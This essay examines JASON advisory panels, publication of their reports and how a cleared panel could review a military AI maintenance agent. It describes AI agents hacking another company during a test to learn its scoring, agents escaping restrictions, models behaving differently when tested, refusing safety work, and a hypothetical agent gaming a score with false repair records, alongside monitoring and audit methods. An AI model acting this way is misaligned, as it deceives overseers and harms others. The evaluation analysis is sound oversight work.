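NNSA's distribution statement on the summary is dated January 29, 2026, two months earlier than the summary itself. Groups that were suing NNSA over its production plans believed that it had held an unclassified summary since the end of 2025, according to SRS Watch's *FOIA Document from NNSA* (2026). SRS Watch, which monitors the Savannah River Site, was one of those groups. The January date makes their belief more plausible but doesn't prove it.

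NNSA was then taking public comments on a draft environmental review of its plans, which could involve up to 205 pits a year. On July 6 the groups' lawyers asked for the summary before the comment period ended. They wrote that NNSA had failed to release it despite requests from members of Congress.

On July 15 the Union of Concerned Scientists published the copy of JASON's study that NNSA had sent in answer to its FOIA request. NNSA had blacked out every sentence of the text, leaving the title, date and distribution statement legible. In *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026), the group pointed out that the two earlier studies had public summaries. The comment period closed on July 16.

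NNSA released the full text of the summary on August 7. Tom Clements, the director of SRS Watch, credited FOIA requests and a threatened lawsuit. On August 13 he filed a late comment asking the agency to put the summary on the record anyway (Clements 2026, *SRS Watch Files PEIS Comment on JASON Report*). NNSA was still withholding the full report when Liang wrote in September.

NNSA gave inconsistent reasons for limiting the summary. The distribution statement listed "Critical Technology", but in July the agency cited the exemption for internal deliberations. Neither reason looks strong now, because the two pages contain no design data and the public had been able to read JASON's advice on the same subject twice before.

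NNSA released the summary 135 days after the date on it, the same time it had taken to send the 2019 letter to the Senate, so the delay alone wasn't unusual. No public account explains who decided to black out the summary, and an official may simply have applied a routine exemption to a document marked for limited distribution. But blacking it out made a mild and partly helpful document look damaging.

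### What each side quotes

In its draft environmental review, NNSA justified more pit production partly as a way to "mitigate risks associated with plutonium aging," and it rejected relying on the more than 15,000 pits in storage partly because they are aging too. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, was more candid in 2021. He said scientists couldn't prove that the existing pits would fail or that they would work, and that the answer was to make new ones "immediately." Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026) collects these statements. SRS Watch complains that the agency avoids discussing the 2006 finding that pits last a century or more.

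Mason's argument is reasonable, but it would apply to almost any old component. An official still has to weigh the risk against the cost of removing it, and NNSA's working estimate for the Savannah River plant alone is $25 billion.

The critics have been selective too. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) reported that aging doesn't threaten the existing stockpile but left out the advice to establish production capability. Dylan Spaulding, who made the statement, did include that advice in his October article with Asplund.

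Nuclear Watch New Mexico quoted the advice but claimed that the study showed "little, if any, change since 2006," although the Jasons had written that effects began to appear after 2010. SRS Watch quoted the whole sentence about production and concluded that production wasn't the priority, but the Jasons had included production capability among the things that NNSA must prioritize.

In *Once secret report on atomic weapons production released*, Fretwell (2026) wrote that NNSA didn't share the critics' view of the document. He described the Jasons as recommending that the agency continue with its plans to produce pits, which goes somewhat further than "capabilities that may be needed." Paying for a factory that can make pits if necessary is very different from paying for one that makes 80 or 205 a year.

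Spaulding and Asplund are right that the summary doesn't support either number, but it doesn't rule them out, because the Jasons were studying the aging research and not how many pits the country needs. Nuclear Watch New Mexico maintains that all the planned pits are for new warhead designs, not for maintaining existing weapons. If so, aging has little to do with the decision, and JASON has done three studies on a question that wouldn't settle it. A sponsor can cause this without intending to, by continuing to ask the technical question it can most easily defend.

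### Reports that sponsors kept to themselves

The pit summary came out within five months. Other unclassified JASON reports have taken longer or stayed hidden.

In May 2009 the Jasons told the Pentagon that important parts of its basic research were "broken" and that more money wouldn't fix them. The office that oversaw defense research, then JASON's main sponsor, withheld most of the 60-page unclassified report as "subjective evaluations, opinions and recommendations" that it was still considering. The Federation of American Scientists (2009) reported that one of the few passages the office released was about Chinese universities overtaking Berkeley and Michigan as sources of PhD recipients.

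Congress already had the report and quoted its harshest findings in public when it finished the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2010. The Pentagon released the report after an appeal in May 2010, according to O'Reilly's *Government-Funded Research*. It's hard to see how the delay protected a decision rather than the office making it.

As far as anyone outside knows, two reports from 2016 had no such second reader. Aftergood reported in 2019 that the Department of Agriculture had withheld one of them, *New Techniques for Evaluating Crop Production*. DARPA rejected an appeal for the other, *Counterspace*, in 2019. According to Aftergood, the report was unclassified, but DARPA argued that it was deliberative and contained information subject to arms export controls. The second reason may well be sound, since the title refers to ways of attacking or disabling satellites. It's much harder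 to see why a method for estimating harvests should stay secret for years.

The slowest answer came in a letter from the Department of Defense (2021). Aftergood had filed a FOIA request in January 2015, and six years later the department told him that it had found 528 pages and would withhold all of them under a law that protects technical data with military or space uses. The Pentagon's JASON program manager made the decision. He presumably knew the material better than anyone else there, but he also had to keep JASON's customers happy.

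### An open study that the sponsor used

By contrast, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, asked JASON in 2019 for an unclassified report that academics could widely read and discuss, on whether foreign governments were exploiting the openness of American research. In 2022 Congress required NSF to identify sensitive research areas, and a spending measure directed the agency to keep a list of all the open research it funded that might help foreign militaries. NSF then asked JASON for advice again.

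JASON's *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024) is approved for public release (Distribution Statement A) and prints the whole tasking as an appendix. NSF asked six questions about how it might draw up and review its list. The appendix also includes the laws behind the questions and NSF's suggestion that the Jasons use quantum information science as a test case.

The Jasons advised against keeping a comprehensive list. They found that two projects in the same subfield can carry very different risks, and that scientists can rarely foresee the uses of early research. They also warned that formal controls would raise costs and drive some people out of American research. They suggested that NSF and the applicant judge each project before peer review, starting with a pilot program.

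NSF published the report and promised new procedures by May 24, 2024, the deadline set by law. In June it announced a process called TRUST for checking grant proposals. According to an NSF memo, JASON's work "helped inform" the national security part of the process, and Nextgov's *NSF releases new framework for ensuring security in scientific research* (2024) reported that the TRUST trial would begin with quantum research. According to AIP, NSF also used the report to tell Congress that the list Congress wanted could be counterproductive.

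NSF adopted the main recommendation, at least for a trial. Its research security office was "very nervous" about reviewing every grant this way, because the agency receives more than 43,000 proposals a year.

NSF had an easier choice than NNSA because the advice suited an agency that believes in open science and gave it a respectable argument against a task Congress had assigned. The advice probably suited the Jasons too, since many of them are professors whose universities would have had to apply the controls. The case is therefore weak evidence that sponsors will publish advice they dislike. It does show that JASON will reject the premise of a tasking, as it did with the list, and that publishing the tasking lets everyone see this.

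### Terms that would limit the sponsor

Congress ordered all three pit studies, but NNSA was the customer, received the reports and decided on their release. In 2009 a House subcommittee asked for JASON's review of warhead repairs and released the summary itself, so the public got the findings and NNSA's reply on the same day.

A legislature that wants advice on military AI should be a full client of the panel. Its staff would approve the tasking, and the panel would deliver the report to the committee and the department on the same day. Legislators will quote selectively too, and a committee that likes a weapons program may be no more eager for bad news than the department is. But if the two want different things, sending the report to both is still better than sending it to only one.

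The tasking should also guarantee a public summary written by the advisers. NSF's 2019 request is a precedent. If the subject is secret, security officers could have 30 days to strike out particular passages, giving a written reason for each. If they miss the deadline, the summary would be published as written. The panel should publish the tasking with the summary, and its members should be free to correct anyone who misquotes them, including the sponsor.

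Suppose a panel tests the program that monitors the air base's maintenance agent, and the program misses 14 of the 200 false repair records when the agreed limit was ten. The summary can give those numbers, while the explanation of how the false records got through belongs in the classified report. Security officers may reply that even the numbers would help an enemy find the weakness. That could justify withholding them until the company fixes the fault, but the delay needs an end date.

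Some officials go to JASON because it is discreet. If every answer had to be published, they might not ask about doubtful programs, and the panel might do very few studies. A sensible rule would require a public summary when a legislature orders the study or when the military already uses the system, and would let officials ask privately about ideas that are still on paper.

Finally, the sponsor should have to reply by a fixed date. Nobody had to answer JASON's climate warning in 1979, and officials commissioned more studies. NNSA's 2020 letter to the Senate is a better example, because the agency stated its position and attached the laboratories' responses, but the letter took four and a half months. A company could replace the AI model under review in that time, so 30 days would be a better deadline.

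The reply should state which recommendations the department accepts, who will carry them out and by when, and why it rejects the rest. Officials can easily accept a recommendation "in principle" and do nothing. A legislature could prevent some of this inaction by withholding money for expanding the system until the reply arrives. While the department prepared its reply, the agent at the air base could keep its existing duties except closing repair orders, which it would have lost when the monitoring program failed the test.

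## Can generalist scientists judge AI alignment?

Publishing a panel's advice and requiring the department to reply help only if the advice is good. JASON's members learn each sponsor's subject as they go, and they learned climate science well in 1979. Alignment may be harder to learn in a summer. The best evidence is JASON's 2016 study of artificial intelligence for the Pentagon, because enough time has passed to check its conclusions.

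### What the Pentagon asked

The Pentagon's research and engineering office commissioned the study. It noted in the tasking that robots and other intelligent systems worked well in narrow settings but badly in open, uncertain ones. It concluded that "we must develop the science base for general machine intelligence". This is also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and means the ability of a machine to perform any intellectual task a person can.

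The office then asked JASON whether researchers had made the breakthroughs that general intelligence would need to acquire knowledge, whether machines could reason and plan in situations they only partly understood, and whether scientists knew enough about human social thinking to build systems that people would trust. In its fourth and last question, it cited a 2015 open letter on the risks of AI and asked whether the military could make sure that "these systems do what we want them to do." That is close to a definition of alignment, so JASON was asked about the problem a decade ago.

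Seventeen people briefed JASON over three days in June and July 2016. Nine were professors, seven were government officials and one, Peter Norvig, worked for Google. The briefings were unclassified and covered no weapons under development. One industry speaker was too few, since JASON itself found that much of the leading research was possible only for large organizations with huge data sets and many computers.

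Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the last talk, on the prospects for general intelligence. He was already warning in public that a capable machine with a badly chosen goal could be dangerous. JASON published only the titles of the talks, so outsiders don't know how much of this he told the group.

### The verdict on general AI

JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) rejected the premise of its assignment. The Jasons found that AI was advancing quickly but one task at a time. They described AGI as a small research area that got more public attention than its size or success warranted, and advised the Pentagon to make only a modest investment in it. They thought that deep learning, the technique behind the recent advances, might affect AGI "only modestly."

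Deep learning trains a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the network's answers match a large set of examples.

That forecast was wrong. The general-purpose models of 2026 are deep neural networks, and a single model can write software, solve mathematical problems and carry out long tasks on its own. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *International AI Safety Report* that three leading developers had strengthened their safeguards because they couldn't rule out that new models would help someone build a biological weapon. People still argue about whether any system counts as AGI, but hardly anyone would now say that deep learning has contributed little to progress toward it.

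Few experts did better at the time. Almost three years later, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) still reported general agreement that human-level AI was many decades away. The transformer, the network design behind today's models, came out in June 2017, five months after JASON's report.

Still, the Jasons had most of the clues. They explained how a network could learn language by predicting each next word in sentences, which is how developers now begin training their largest models. They also saw that results improved when networks, data and computing power grew together. They gave the example of a photograph of a street musician. No machine could then say whether a passer-by was about to put money in the musician's bag, but the Jasons thought that a deep learning system trained on a large enough record of human activity might produce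 a plausible discussion of the question.

The Jasons didn't apply that thought to their forecast. They reported that researchers designed networks to train in two weeks or less on 8 to 16 graphics processors, the chips that do the calculations. Companies later used many thousands to train a network. The Jasons understood the technique but underestimated how much money people would spend on it, which is an easy mistake for scientists who hear mainly from other scientists.

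### The dismissal of existential threats

The Jasons wrote that, to most computer scientists, claims of an existential threat from AI "seem at best uninformed." They cited no survey. Instead, they quoted a panel of prominent AI researchers who had found no cause for concern that AI was an *imminent* threat and had looked only as far as 2030. That finding doesn't show that people who warn of a more distant danger are uninformed.

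The Jasons also tied the danger to machines with long-term goals of their own, which nobody had built. But the air base's maintenance agent doesn't need such goals to close repair orders for work that no mechanic has done. It only needs to be trained on a score that rises when it closes them. The Jasons described this kind of training, in which the designer gives a computer a score and lets it find out which actions raise it, but they didn't ask what would happen if the score was a poor measure of what the designer wanted.

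They could have asked about AI safety. In June 2016, the month of the first briefings, researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities published a list of practical safety problems, including AI systems gaming their scores. That October the White House issued a report on AI. According to MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), it acknowledged the debate about AI risk and recommended research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage the challenges they might bring. MIRI is a research institute devoted to that risk, and it welcomed the mention. But the recommendation still shows that officials could take the subject seriously without predicting disaster.

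Readers took the dismissal further than the Jasons had. A trade publication ran the story under the headline *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*, which the Jasons had not done. The Federation of American Scientists also suggested that a robot revolt might always remain fiction, but it gave as much space to JASON's warning about reliability, which was the stronger part of the study.

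### The warning about reliability

Military systems need qualities that engineers call the "ilities", including reliability, maintainability and verifiability. The Jasons found deep learning weak on all of them. They used a scheme by the computer scientist Mary Shaw, in which a field begins as a craft, becomes a commercial trade that works by trial and error, and matures into professional engineering based on science. They placed deep learning early in the commercial stage.

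They doubted that it would mature as ordinary software had. Engineers can write the code around a network carefully, but training sets the weights, which depend on the training examples and even on their order. Two networks trained for the same job will have different weights and will probably disagree on unusual cases. Nobody can know how a network will respond to every possible input.

Their main example was a 2015 experiment in which a network identified a photograph as a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. Researchers then added a faint pattern calculated from the network's weights. The picture still looked like the same panda to a person, but the network called it a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

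A little arithmetic explains how such a faint pattern can do this. A simple network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A color image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains 3 million numbers. Suppose every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. If an attacker changes each number by 0.007 in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by

3,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.007 = 21.

If the changes are the same size but random, most of them cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 0.01. The attack is roughly 1,700 times stronger than equally faint random noise, so a tester who tried only random noise would conclude that the network is robust. Real networks have many layers, so the numbers differ, but any physicist can follow the reasoning and its implications for testing.

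JASON rightly concluded that the military's testers would have to go beyond the stated requirements and look for weaknesses outside the system's expected behavior, because some errors are much worse than others and nobody can list them all beforehand.

Nine years later this still holds. The New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, concluded in March that general-purpose models weren't fit for uses where a failure could injure people, because of problems with reliability, understanding what the models were doing and intervening in their workings during operation. According to Bengio and colleagues, attacks that hide malicious instructions in a model's input succeed less often than they used to, but skilled attackers allowed ten tries still get through about half the time.

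| JASON's judgment in 2017 | How it looks in late 2026 | What the Jasons could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning may affect AGI only modestly | Wrong | Most experts agreed with them, but their own report contained clues |
| Claims of an existential threat seem "at best uninformed" | Too dismissive; experts still disagree | Their evidence covered only near-term threats |
| Neural networks lack reliability and are hard to verify | Right | They worked it out from how networks learn |
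| Policy holds back self-driving cars more than technology does | Wrong; the engineering took years longer | Their chapter on military uses predicted a decade or more of hard work on similar vehicles |
| Models with built-in knowledge of a problem will be fruitful rivals | Partly right, but networks trained on huge data sets have led | A reasonable bet |
| Leading research needs large organizations | Right | Already visible |
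| AI systems need regular retraining, and military purchasing must allow for it | Right | Commercial software already worked this way |

The Jasons did best where they could reason from how the technology works, and worst when they relied on what people in the field thought. They also made slips that a specialist would have corrected, such as writing that computers had passed the human standard at captioning images when their figures were for the much simpler task of naming what a picture shows. Specialist review would also have improved the dismissive sentence about existential threats.

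JASON's next public AI study was for the health department, which asked in 2017 how AI would shape medicine over the following ten years. The Federation of American Scientists website has a selection of unclassified JASON reports up to January 2022, and none of them are on alignment. JASON may have done classified work on it, but sponsors have no published example to help them assess how well the group would judge alignment.

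### Havana syndrome

The AI study can be judged against how the technology later developed. JASON's work on "Havana syndrome" is a useful test of what happens when later events don't settle the question. From late 2016, American diplomats in Cuba reported strange sounds followed by headaches, dizziness and other symptoms, and some suspected a secret weapon.

JASON studied recordings of the sounds in 2018 and concluded that crickets had most likely made them, and that microwaves or ultrasound were unlikely causes of the diplomats' experiences. In December 2020 a National Academies committee with more medical expertise instead found that pulsed radio-frequency energy, which includes microwaves, was the most plausible explanation for the sudden symptoms at the start of some cases. A panel advising the intelligence agencies also found this plausible in 2022. The next year most of those agencies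 judged it very unlikely that a foreign adversary was responsible.

JASON returned to the subject in 2021 to evaluate the potential causes of incidents involving embassy staff more generally. The dispute continued anyway, and it's still hard to say which panel was right.

The panels disagreed partly because they started from different evidence, and each was most confident about the evidence it knew how to analyze. JASON could match a recording to a cricket, but that didn't explain why people fell ill. The Academies' committee started with the patients, whose symptoms varied and who had often been examined long after falling ill.

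Similarly, computer scientists might find an innocent explanation for every strange entry in the maintenance agent's logs, while mechanics might remember aircraft that came back with the same fault. A panel that included only one of those groups would probably write a clear report that missed much of the problem.

### The case for generalists

Outsiders can reject an idea that insiders have stopped questioning. In 2008 an intelligence office asked JASON whether high-frequency gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space, posed a threat to national security. The Jasons found that the proposed uses were "fundamentally wrong" and that there could be no threat. Basic physics ruled out the proposed devices, so the Jasons didn't need to be experts in them.

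Generalist scientists can also report that a problem can't yet be solved. In 2004 JASON was asked to redesign a sonar signal so that it would harm fewer whales. It reported that this was not yet possible, because nobody knew enough about how sonar led whales to beach themselves. A specialist whose next grant depended on developing a new signal might have been more reluctant to report that.

Some AI safety claims would benefit from this treatment. Bengio and colleagues describe a common strategy called defense in depth, in which developers use several safeguards in sequence so that one can stop what another misses. Suppose there are three, and each misses one attack in ten. If their failures are unrelated, only one attack in a thousand gets through. If all three miss the same attacks, one in ten gets through. An outsider with no special knowledge of AI could ask the company for evidence that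 the failures are unrelated. JASON knows this kind of problem from its work on nuclear weapons, as its 2015 tasking covered faults that might disable several types of warhead at once.

Generalists also have less stake in the field's internal disputes. In 2016 two of the professors who briefed JASON argued for building AI on models of human thought. The Jasons heard them out but rightly placed such systems among the areas that were not about to advance rapidly. Still, they had preferences of their own. They mocked deep learning's reliance on data as a "dogma" and were drawn to methods that build in knowledge of the problem, such as a program that helps tell nuclear tests from earthquakes. Physicists like models they can understand, but the field moved away from such models.

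### The case against them

Generalists have little to reason from when they judge alignment. JASON based its climate model on physics, but alignment has no equivalent, and even its goal is hard to define. Bengio and colleagues report that developers struggle to specify desired behavior precisely enough that a model shows it reliably in all its uses. Training often relies on people rating a model's answers, and these ratings can be inconsistent or wrong.

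Some findings would also surprise a newcomer. Researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. A careful outsider reviewing that training might have checked only the code. Specialists know to check the models' behavior on other subjects too, although they learned this from experiments rather than theory.

A panel can't simply adopt the specialists' view, because specialists disagree. In 2023 prominent AI scientists signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The teaching company DeepLearning.AI responded with a letter to its readers, *Existential Risk?*, whose writer respected some of the signatories but didn't understand their fear. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepted that very capable AI might pose extreme risks but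 argued that other harms were more urgent.

The international review tried to bring the two sides together. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could escape human control; Arvind Narayanan, who thinks people should treat AI as a normal technology; and Russell and Thomas Dietterich, who both briefed JASON in 2016. The review is careful and useful, but it mostly describes what researchers have tried and how uncertain the effects are. It carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of its chair, writers or advisers.

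Surveys don't settle the question either. Respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey disagreed so widely about the chance of losing control of AI that a panel of five of them could reach almost any conclusion, depending on whom the organizers invited.

The evidence also goes out of date quickly. In July 2025 Brookings mentioned signs that progress had slowed. A year later AI agents were escaping their restrictions and breaking into other companies' computers. A JASON member who had mastered the research in one summer would have to relearn much of it by the next.

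Physicists may struggle most with a model that behaves better during tests than in use, because little in their training prepares them for it. Auditors, fraud investigators and psychologists routinely expect this sort of behavior. JASON has tended to avoid social science, so a panel on alignment would need to recruit from outside its usual fields.

### Sorting the questions

A sponsor therefore shouldn't ask whether generalists can judge alignment in general. It should divide the problem into questions and decide who can answer each one. For the air base's maintenance agent, the division might look like this:

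| Question | Who could answer it |
|---|---|
| Do the company's tests support the claims it makes for the agent? | Generalists |
| Can the agent reach the supply system, or keep running after someone switches it off? | Generalists with a computer security expert |
| Could one fault defeat the agent's limits and the monitoring program together? | Generalists, with help from specialists |
| Did the testers try as hard as a skilled attacker would? | Specialists |
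| Did the agent behave differently because it recognized a test? | Specialists, and only in part |
| Could further training on repair records change its behavior in other tasks? | Specialists, by experiment |
| Will it behave in war as it did in testing? | Nobody yet |
| How likely is a more capable version to escape control? | Nobody yet |

Most of the questions for generalists concern the evidence and the equipment around the agent. If the agent has no password for the supply system and no way to reach a second computer, the commander depends much less on how it would use that access. The Jasons could check such limits well, and their findings would still be useful after the company updated the model, as long as the limits hadn't changed.

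The specialist questions need people who have recently trained and attacked such models. They can look for signs that the agent noticed a test, perhaps by examining its internal calculations or by hiding tests among ordinary repair orders. Finding such signs would be strong evidence of a problem, but finding none would be weak evidence of safety, because the agent might have noticed without leaving a trace that anyone knows how to read. Generalists would be useful as critics, since specialists can become attached to their own methods. A physicist, for example, might ask how often a method finds a fault planted on purpose.

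On the last two questions, the panel should report that it can't answer, as the Jasons did with sonar. That won't please a sponsor who has to decide whether to use the agent, but the panel could still help by identifying which decisions depend on the missing answers. If the agent only suggests which repairs to do first and a mechanic signs each order, the base can probably accept the uncertainty. If it can ground or release aircraft on its own, the commander is relying on an assurance that no scientist, generalist or specialist, can currently give.

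## How a cleared panel would review a military AI system

A panel can judge the evidence for one particular use of an AI agent even if it can't predict how the agent will behave in war. It has to specify the use and the harm it wants to rule out, obtain the developer's argument that the system is safe, and get access to the system. It then looks for evidence against the argument, states its confidence and sets a date to repeat the review. Civilian reviewers did much of this at AI companies in 2026, and their accounts are a good guide to what can go wrong.

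### The use and the harm

The question of whether the air base's maintenance agent is "safe" is too vague for a commander to act on. The panel should write down which version of the agent it is judging, on which network, with which passwords, and whose approval the agent needs before it closes a repair order. It should then name the harm, such as an aircraft flying after the agent has recorded a repair that no mechanic did.

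The panel has to decide how broadly to define the harms it will study. A narrow definition makes testing easy but leaves out harms such as an agent diverting spare parts. "Loss of control" covers nearly everything, so no test could rule it out. Two or three specific harms are probably enough for one study, provided the report lists the ones the panel left out. If the draft concludes that the model is "well aligned", the panel is no longer answering the commander's question.

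### The developer's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, notes that the method has spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings. The setting matters to a military buyer because a company's case for its public model in an office doesn't cover a retrained copy on a flight line.

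The panel could write the case itself, but the developer knows the system better, and a panel that wrote the argument would end up defending it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside reviewers try to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims. The weakness is that a developer can leave out a danger, so the panel should compare the claims with its own list of harms. For the maintenance agent, part of the case might look like this:

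| Claim | Evidence the developer might offer | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't close an order without a mechanic's signature | The code of the software check, with test results | One order closed without a signature |
| The monitoring program catches false records if the check fails | Results on planted false records | More misses than the commander agreed to accept |
| The agent keeps the same records whether or not anyone samples them | A comparison of sampled and unsampled weeks | A difference that the workload doesn't explain |

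If nobody can fill in the last column, the claim is too vague to review. "The model has undergone extensive testing" is a common example.

### What companies have let reviewers see

The fullest public account of outside investigators' access to an AI company is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, while taking a cybersecurity test, hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let in two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. They planned to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits.

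OpenAI gave METR's reviewers about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged. Nine OpenAI researchers answered the reviewers' questions. METR concluded that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Those 700 seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

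The investigators couldn't run the model behind about 95 percent of those agents because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. The seven agreed questions didn't cover how training had produced the behavior or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. According to The Decoder, METR had called for investigations that trace misbehavior to particular training runs, and acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

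OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps in a draft, OpenAI supplied every transcript that matched a simple search for use of the agents' main message board. To check the new set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked in the set for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90 percent of the relevant activity. A military panel can run the same check by picking repair orders at random from the base's own files and looking for each one in the logs it has received.

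The transcripts were too long to read, so the investigators relied on AI agents to analyze them. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and METR couldn't rule out that they had lied. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 percent of the agents under investigation. A panel doing this kind of review should also use a different company's model, and plant a few known faults in the logs to see whether the analysis finds them.

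METR took no payment, although it accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits. It admitted that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders had affected some of its wording and redactions, but it stood by its conclusions. JASON's members could feel similar pressure to keep a sponsor.

METR has done two other kinds of review. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorized operations. METR's tester inside Anthropic found the models too incompetent at key steps to do meaningful damage for now.

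The other kind is a review of a written argument. In May METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's case that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR published a second review to cover changes Anthropic was planning to make to its document. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on evidence from an earlier review, for which METR had seen five passages missing from the public version of the report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

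Government institutes usually start testing a model before its release. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, has agreements with developers to test models before and after release. Executive Gov reports that it has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested four frontier models, one of them a pre-release version, to find out whether they would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reported no confirmed sabotage, but some of the models often refused the work. A test that counted only sabotage would have missed these refusals, which matter to a commander who needs the system to do its job.

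Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden misbehavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that examining only the final version of a model is not enough. The model can do harm inside the company before then, the risk depends heavily on the monitoring around it, and models can recognize when they are being tested.

### How much access is enough

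Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe four levels of assurance. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and cost | What reviewers rely on | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests of one system and, largely, the company's word | Any deliberate concealment |
| Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Mostly direct evidence, including the safety case | Undisclosed training runs and skilled fraud |
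| High | Years of continuous access; several million dollars a year | Full information on everything the company does | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records and surprise inspections by several teams | Completely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues thought the two highest levels of assurance weren't yet feasible. A six-week summer study would provide limited assurance, or moderate assurance if permanent staff at a research center gathered evidence for months beforehand. That may be enough for an agent that only suggests repairs, but not for one that can release aircraft on its own.

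Companies are starting to offer more access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware and office space but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Evaluators at Anthropic's lowest tier of access do narrower studies and need the company's approval to publish.

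OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements gave them less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged in September.

A cleared panel can use these civilian reviews as evidence, but it should check who did them. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, already runs a joint business group with the company, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that firms with other significant business with a developer shouldn't review its systems.

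The military has more leverage than METR did because it is a customer. Its purchase contract can require access to the model, its training record, its logs, enough computing power to run tests, and staff who can answer questions freely. The contract may need to protect those staff explicitly. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

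The panel's access is inadequate if the developer picks the transcripts, a lawyer attends every interview, or the panel can't run the model itself. Brundage and colleagues recommend that if a company refuses access without a good reason, reviewers should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. The panel would report any claim it couldn't check as a result as unsupported, even if it had found nothing wrong.

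### Secret networks, modified models and military logs

A model on a secret network is a separate copy. Updates may reach it late, and the developer's engineers can't examine it unless they have clearances. The panel therefore needs the copy the base uses, on a test network with the same classification. It also needs a second model there to help read the logs, and enough computing power for both. CAISI's agreements, which allow testing in classified environments, are a precedent.

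The panel would need to test the maintenance agent on a network isolated from live systems, because testing it on the real supply system could cause the harm the panel was trying to rule out. AISI found that agents had acted out of scope during one of its own routine cyber evaluations. According to IT Brief UK, it responded by tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reviewing its test designs so that containment doesn't depend on a model's good behavior.

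The military version of a model may also differ from the public one. A model that refuses to discuss weapons is of little use to an ordnance officer, so the developer may train it to refuse less. The developer may also train it further on secret documents. Either change could affect other behavior, so test results from the public version are only partial evidence of how the military version will behave. A simple warning sign is a safety case whose test results are for a different version number than the model at the base.

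The logs are the hardest problem. The base knows what the agent did but not how the company trained it, and the company may never see the failures because the logs are secret. Embedded civilian evaluators may not see them either, since Anthropic doesn't give even METR access to customer data. A cleared panel might be the only group able to compare the training record with the logs. It would then have to decide how much to tell the company, whose engineers can't fix a fault they don't know about. One solution is to reproduce the fault with invented aircraft and parts, and have security officers clear that version.

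### What clean trials can prove

The panel then has to look for evidence against each claim. It can rerun the developer's tests, which is quick and may catch cherry-picked results, or write its own, which is slower but more likely to find something new. It should do both, because different tests can give conflicting results. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorized scope. In September AISI found that in simulations Astra made unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be true, since a model might behave better in ordinary work and worse in a cyberattack exercise. A panel that had run only OpenAI's tests would have missed the second result.

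Even a long series of clean trials proves less than most people expect. Suppose testers run the maintenance agent through *n* independent repair orders and find no false records. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

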